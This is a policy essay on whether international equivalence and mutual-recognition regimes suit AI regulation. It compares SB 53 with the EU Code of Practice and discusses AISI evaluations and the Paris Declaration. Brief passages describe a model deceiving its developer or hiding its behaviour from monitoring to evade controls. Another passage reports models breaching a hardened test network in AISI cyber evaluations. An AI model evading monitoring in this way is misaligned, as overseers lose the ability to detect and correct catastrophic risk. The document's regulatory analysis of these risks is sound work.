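Lehane wrote that the Code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". Incident reporting is a good way to check this claim because SB 53 and the Code are both specific about it. The table compares SB 53 as enacted with the Code as published in July 2025, and also lists the AI Act's fines.

| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
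|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of model weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk | (a) Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; (b) a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights; (c) a death; (d) serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law |
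| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | From learning of the model's involvement: 2 days for (a), 5 for (b), 10 for (c), 15 for (d) |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour warnings, an appropriate authority such as the police | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

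(Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so whoever copies them has the model. A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is, roughly, one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.)

If someone steals a copy of a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer must report the theft to the EU AI Office within five days but does not have to report it to California.

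If a developer loses control of a model and someone dies as a result, the Code gives the developer ten days to report the incident and SB 53 gives it fifteen. If the model still threatens other people, California requires a warning within 24 hours, much sooner than the Code requires in any case.

Suppose a model in ordinary use starts hiding its behaviour from the developer's monitoring, which materially raises the risk of a catastrophe but has not yet caused harm. SB 53 requires the developer to report this within fifteen days. The Code probably doesn't require a report unless the episode is also a cybersecurity breach, because its other triggers all depend on harm that has already occurred.

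The Code is stricter in some cases and looser in others. A regulator that compared the two duties item by item would have to reject it, but one that compared them as a whole would probably accept it, since CSIS concludes that the EU regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any state law. The term "substantially equivalent" doesn't specify which method to use, a problem food regulators have also had. The hidden-behaviour case should worry California most, because a report there comes early enough to prevent harm. A sensible arrangement might accept Code reports for incidents that both texts cover and keep the state's own duty for the rest.

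The EU's maximum penalty is far higher than California's, but the difference matters less than it seems to because only the EU can impose its penalty. California's Attorney General enforces SB 53, and under Lehane's proposal would have had no case against a signatory that reported late.

Federal testing agreements do much worse in this comparison. According to CSIS, they provide for evaluating a model before release, so they cannot replace a duty to report what happens afterwards.

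There is little practical experience with any of this. California's first annual summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Most countries may have no incident-reporting duty to compare. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and reported that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

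### Voluntary arrangements

In 2024 the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted a common arrangement for products that contain AI, such as medical equipment and industrial robots. *Compliance of products with embedded artificial intelligence* (United Nations, 2024) suggests matching the assessment to the risk. An independent assessor would check high-risk products, suppliers could declare their own compliance for medium-risk products, and low-risk products might need no assessment.

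Adoption of the arrangement is voluntary, and no agency has to accept a particular certificate. Agencies that adopt it "signify their acceptance" of third-party assessments of a product's AI, whether or not their countries already have a mutual recognition agreement. In the declaration they sign, however, they pledge only to work towards convergence, identify "mutually recognizable" procedures, and propose examples that might eventually become a basis for recognition.

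The arrangement's drafters also cautioned that no standard can describe an AI system's functioning well enough for compliance to prove the product safe, and that assessors can't look inside these systems to test them. They therefore wanted regular independent audits after sale, partly because remote updates can change a product that has already passed. An importing regulator that accepted a foreign certificate under the arrangement would still have much to check.

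Accreditation bodies, which vouch for the competence of certifiers and laboratories, also have recognition arrangements, and inside the EU these have legal force. Each EU country has one national accreditation body, and a 2008 regulation requires authorities in other EU countries to accept its accreditations if the body has passed peer review. Jacobs and colleagues explain that accreditation is also the preferred way for a prospective notified body to prove its competence. For assessments under the AI Act's own procedure, the European association of accreditation bodies has made a non-binding recommendation to use a standard meant for product certifiers.

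Beyond the EU, accreditation bodies built two global networks, the International Accreditation Forum and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, whose members agree to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. These agreements bind the members, not governments. For example, a Japanese company might hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, from a certifier accredited in Japan. A German customer may well accept that certificate, but a German regulator doesn't have to, because under the AI Act only harmonised standards listed in the EU's Official Journal create a presumption of compliance, and the Japanese certifier could act as a notified body only under an Article 39 agreement.

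## Whether AI meets the conditions that equivalence needs

Advocates of recognition for AI usually begin with the cost of testing the same product twice. In a chapter on Industry 4.0 in the volume edited by Peng and colleagues, Lim reports that around half the concerns members raised in the WTO's TBT committee over ten years were about conformity assessment, and expects such testing to become more complex as products become more connected. The WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025) cites a study by Cernat in which a mutual recognition agreement tended to raise the value of exports by 15–40%, and a firm's chance of exporting new products to new markets by up to 50%. These figures describe mutual recognition agreements in general and may be too high for AI, because negotiators tend to finish agreements in the sectors where recognition is easiest, as the few working parts of the EU–US agreement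 suggest.

Equivalence also has political advantages. Lim points out that it lets a firm sell abroad while following its home country's rules, and lets each country keep the regulation it prefers. That could help with AI rules that rest on views about morality, religion or privacy, which Lim doubts international standards can harmonise. Some scholars the WTO surveyed thought AI wasn't ready for a global treaty, but two willing regulators can start without one. They already have a forum in the WTO's TBT committee. The EU notified its draft AI Act there in 2021, other members later discussed it as a trade concern, and Kenya notified an AI code of practice in 2024.

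This case rests on the TBT Agreement, and Lim and the WTO both cite its provisions on equivalence and test results. The WTO also cites Meltzer, who in 2023 described mutual recognition agreements as important for stopping duplicate certification from becoming a barrier to trade in AI products. Lim mentions the SPS Agreement only in passing, and the WTO discusses the SPS committee's interest in using AI for food regulation, which is a different subject.

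The TBT Agreement only encourages countries to accept each other's rules as equivalent. A duty to accept them, like the one in Article 4 of the SPS Agreement, would make sense for AI only if five conditions hold. A country must be able to state the level of protection it wants, and evidence must be able to show that different measures reach that level. Regulators must be able to trust each other's work, and a finding of equivalence must stay valid long enough to be useful. Finally, refusing recognition must keep the risk out of the country that refuses.

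### Stating a level of protection

Regulators can measure the risk from salmonella in chicken by counting bacteria in a sample or illnesses per million servings, so an exporter can find out whether it meets a limit. There is no comparable unit for the risk that hiring software treats an applicant unfairly. The WTO notes that societies may differ in what they mean by values like fairness and in how much weight they give them. It also cites Gornet and Maxwell (2024), who accept that standards can spread good practice on fundamental rights but argue that a standard can never settle how much risk to a right is acceptable. Even if two countries both prohibit discrimination, an exporter that satisfies one would still not know what it has to prove to the other.

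Other scholars the WTO cites think standards could build on principles that most countries share, such as those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But countries can agree on a principle's wording and still disagree about how much protection it requires. A better answer to the difficulty of quantifying rights is that food regulators don't have to state their level of protection as a number either. Regulators could also turn parts of a right into something measurable. For example, a regulator could require that a hiring tool reject equally qualified men and women at rates no more than two percentage points apart. That would leave out much of what people mean by fairness, but an exporter could test whether its tool met the requirement.

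Catastrophic harm is fairly easy to define, and California's SB 53 defines it by the number of casualties or the amount of damage. But a level of protection must also specify how often the harm would be tolerable, and SB 53's definition doesn't.

Developers have set a different kind of threshold. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. This describes how dangerous the model is, much as a laboratory might describe a strain of salmonella. Public safety depends on what happens after a model crosses the threshold, and two countries could adopt the same threshold but require very different responses.

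Equivalence is easier to judge for products that can physically injure people. *Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (Kulothungan and Gupta, 2025) cites a figure that Waymo's self-driving cars had 85% fewer accidents than human drivers over more than 7 million miles by 2023. A regulator could set a maximum number of injuries per million miles, then accept either the EU's assessment before sale or the private certification common in the United States, provided the cars stayed within that limit. It is harder to see what injury rate would satisfy China's requirement that developers train these vehicles on state-approved data, because that rule governs the training data and not how safely the cars drive. The EU regulates hiring software heavily too, but that software's main risks are to people's rights, and regulating it does not provide a unit for measuring them.

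### Showing that different measures reach the level

Governments have made some progress on how to test AI. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU set up what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya. The members met in San Diego in 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) coordinates the network in 2026, and AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises the results.

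The members agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check results for errors and state how uncertain they are. Tests should also cover different languages and cultures, because safeguards may not work equally well in all of them. Depending on the test's purpose, evaluators should either draw out a model's best performance or imitate ordinary use.

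The published consensus covers how to run and report a test, but not what result would be good enough, which an equivalence decision depends on. Two institutes could also follow all its principles and publish very different findings on the same model, because one tested it as hard as it could and the other used it as a customer would.

The network left open whether an evaluation should use a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm. Without one, a regulator can't tell how much protection an AI model's 70% score on a test represents. There is also no settled way to test a whole AI system, including its filters and monitoring, rather than just the model inside it, even though people use the whole system. The members and companies at the meeting also didn't settle how much evaluators should publish. The details of a test can help others reproduce a dangerous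 capability, which gives evaluators a reason to withhold evidence that a cheese exporter doesn't have.

None of this rules out equivalence for AI. Food regulators lack an agreed method too, but the US meat inspectorate, FSIS, still recognises foreign systems, partly by judging the regulators who run them. An AI regulator could likewise ask whether a foreign counterpart has the staff, access and powers to catch a dangerous model.

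But FSIS keeps testing shipments at the port, and people who eat bad meat tend to fall ill soon enough for someone to notice. A regulator trying to prevent a rare catastrophe gets much less feedback. Five years without one might mean that the foreign rules work, or it might be luck. Medical AI is more like meat because it provides regular feedback. A hospital can compare a system's reading of a scan with what doctors later find.

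### Trusting another government's tests

Lim observes that regulators may not want to accept a certificate from a foreign body they don't know or trust. Britain and the United States ought to be an easy case, since both belong to the evaluation network.

In September 2026, however, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the news to Politico, which traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and gave the reason "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports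 that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request (cited in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). A month later AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

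The Americans wanted to go first, and don't seem to have doubted the quality of British testing. That may be a bigger obstacle to recognition than doubt would be, because AISI could answer doubts by explaining its methods, but it can't test a model it doesn't have. A food exporter that wants equivalence has to let the importer's inspectors in, but here the US government, in the exporter's position, asked companies to keep AISI out, and developers submit models to AISI only voluntarily.

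The dispute could also be a reason for Britain to rely more on American results, if its own testers sometimes can't see a model. It was also over within three weeks of the first reports. Relying on American results would work if the United States shared them and Britain could check some of them, as FSIS does with its audits. But the United States could withhold test reports on security grounds, as it can with models.

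A medical device maker must show an assessor its technical documentation before selling a device, and its government has less reason to treat the product as a security matter than it has with AI. Politics can still interfere, as it did for Swiss device makers in 2021, but that dispute was about a treaty, not about whether the EU's assessors could examine the devices.

### How long a finding lasts

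Recognition saves effort only if regulators don't have to keep repeating the assessment behind it. FSIS often takes years to assess a foreign country's meat inspection, which is tolerable because meat inspection changes slowly.

AI capabilities change much faster. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and unlike earlier ones it had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of those OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

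GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12, according to Constantin. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The result is therefore evidence of what the models can do, not of how often a member of the public could get them to do it. Even so, if a regulator had begun an equivalence review in April on the assumption that AI couldn't break into a well-defended network, that assumption would have failed within eight months, quite possibly before the first site visit.

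An equivalence finding can cover a country's rules and institutions rather than its individual products. FSIS doesn't reassess Canada whenever a Canadian plant launches a new sausage. Similarly, a country could recognise a foreign rule that requires every frontier model to pass up-to-date tests before release, and that finding might outlast many models.

This is a good reply, but someone has to make sure the tests are up to date. Because the two Astra models always get in, their success rates on Zero Energy can't show which is more dangerous, though their speed and cost can still be compared. A regulator that recognised another country's testing regime would have to keep checking that the tests had kept up with the models. It might suspend recognition automatically whenever a model beat the hardest test available, which would be sensible but would make recognition much less valuable to exporters.

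AI in a medical device should change less between assessments, at least if the manufacturer locks the model before sale, though later updates complicate this. In a discussion of customs duties, the WTO gives the example of a car imported with basic self-driving software, whose owner can later pay for much more autonomy. A regulator that approved the car on import would have approved a rather different product from the upgraded one.

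### Whether refusal keeps the risk out

A country that refuses a shipment of contaminated chicken keeps out the salmonella it carries. Refusal also works for AI medical devices. Customs officers can stop a machine, and hospitals are unlikely to buy software they can't lawfully use. Patients may lose a useful device, but they avoid its errors.

People can use a frontier model over the internet while it runs in a data centre abroad. The importing country can order the developer to block its residents, and a developer with customers and staff there will probably comply, although determined users can disguise their location. Trade law is also uncertain, because WTO members have discussed since 1998 how to classify certain digital products without settling whether software delivered electronically is a good or a service.

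The exporting government has more control over a model that stays on its developer's servers. Earlier in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can copy the model, run it and try to remove its safeguards. A regulator can forbid companies to sell services based on the model, but it can't send the weights back as it could a rejected food shipment.

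Refusal also does little to prevent harm that starts abroad. Suppose country A rejects country B's safety rules and bans B's models. A criminal in country C can still use one of those models to break into a hospital in A. The ban leaves the hospital as exposed as before, and perhaps more so if its security staff can no longer use the model to look for flaws.

This undermines the bargain behind Article 4. A food exporter proves that its product is safe because the importer can keep it out until it does, which protects the importer's consumers in the meantime. The importer doesn't have that protection with a frontier model, so it needs B's rules to be good whether or not it recognises them.

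Refusing market access can still put pressure on developers. A developer that wants European customers has a reason to meet European requirements, and if it builds one model for every market, people elsewhere may benefit too. This may be the best argument for tying market access to frontier safety rules. But refusal puts no pressure on a developer that doesn't want the market, and it comes too late for models whose weights are already public.

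### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris. The governments include Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and the companies include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States and China did not sign.

In the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and testing tools. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, so that others can compare them, and to create a public repository that could hold testing protocols and results.

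Comparable results would make it easier to judge whether two countries' measures protect people equally well. But the signatories will first have to settle questions the evaluation network left open, including how flexible a report template should be and what evaluators should keep secret. The exception for sensitive findings could cover much of what a foreign regulator would most want to know about a dangerous model.

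The declaration does not require signatories to accept each other's results. Its closest provision is a commitment to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", and each authority can decide what it recognises.

The provisions on harm from abroad are also modest. Policymakers recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. That clarity might help victims after the damage is done. The signatories acknowledge the risk of people removing safeguards from models and want to address it while preserving the benefits of open weights, but the declaration contains no method for doing both.

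The United States' absence is a particular problem for recognition, because its government has already tried to decide when Britain may see American models. OpenAI and Anthropic did sign, committing to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". But neither company can promise that the US government will let a foreign institute test the company's next model before release.
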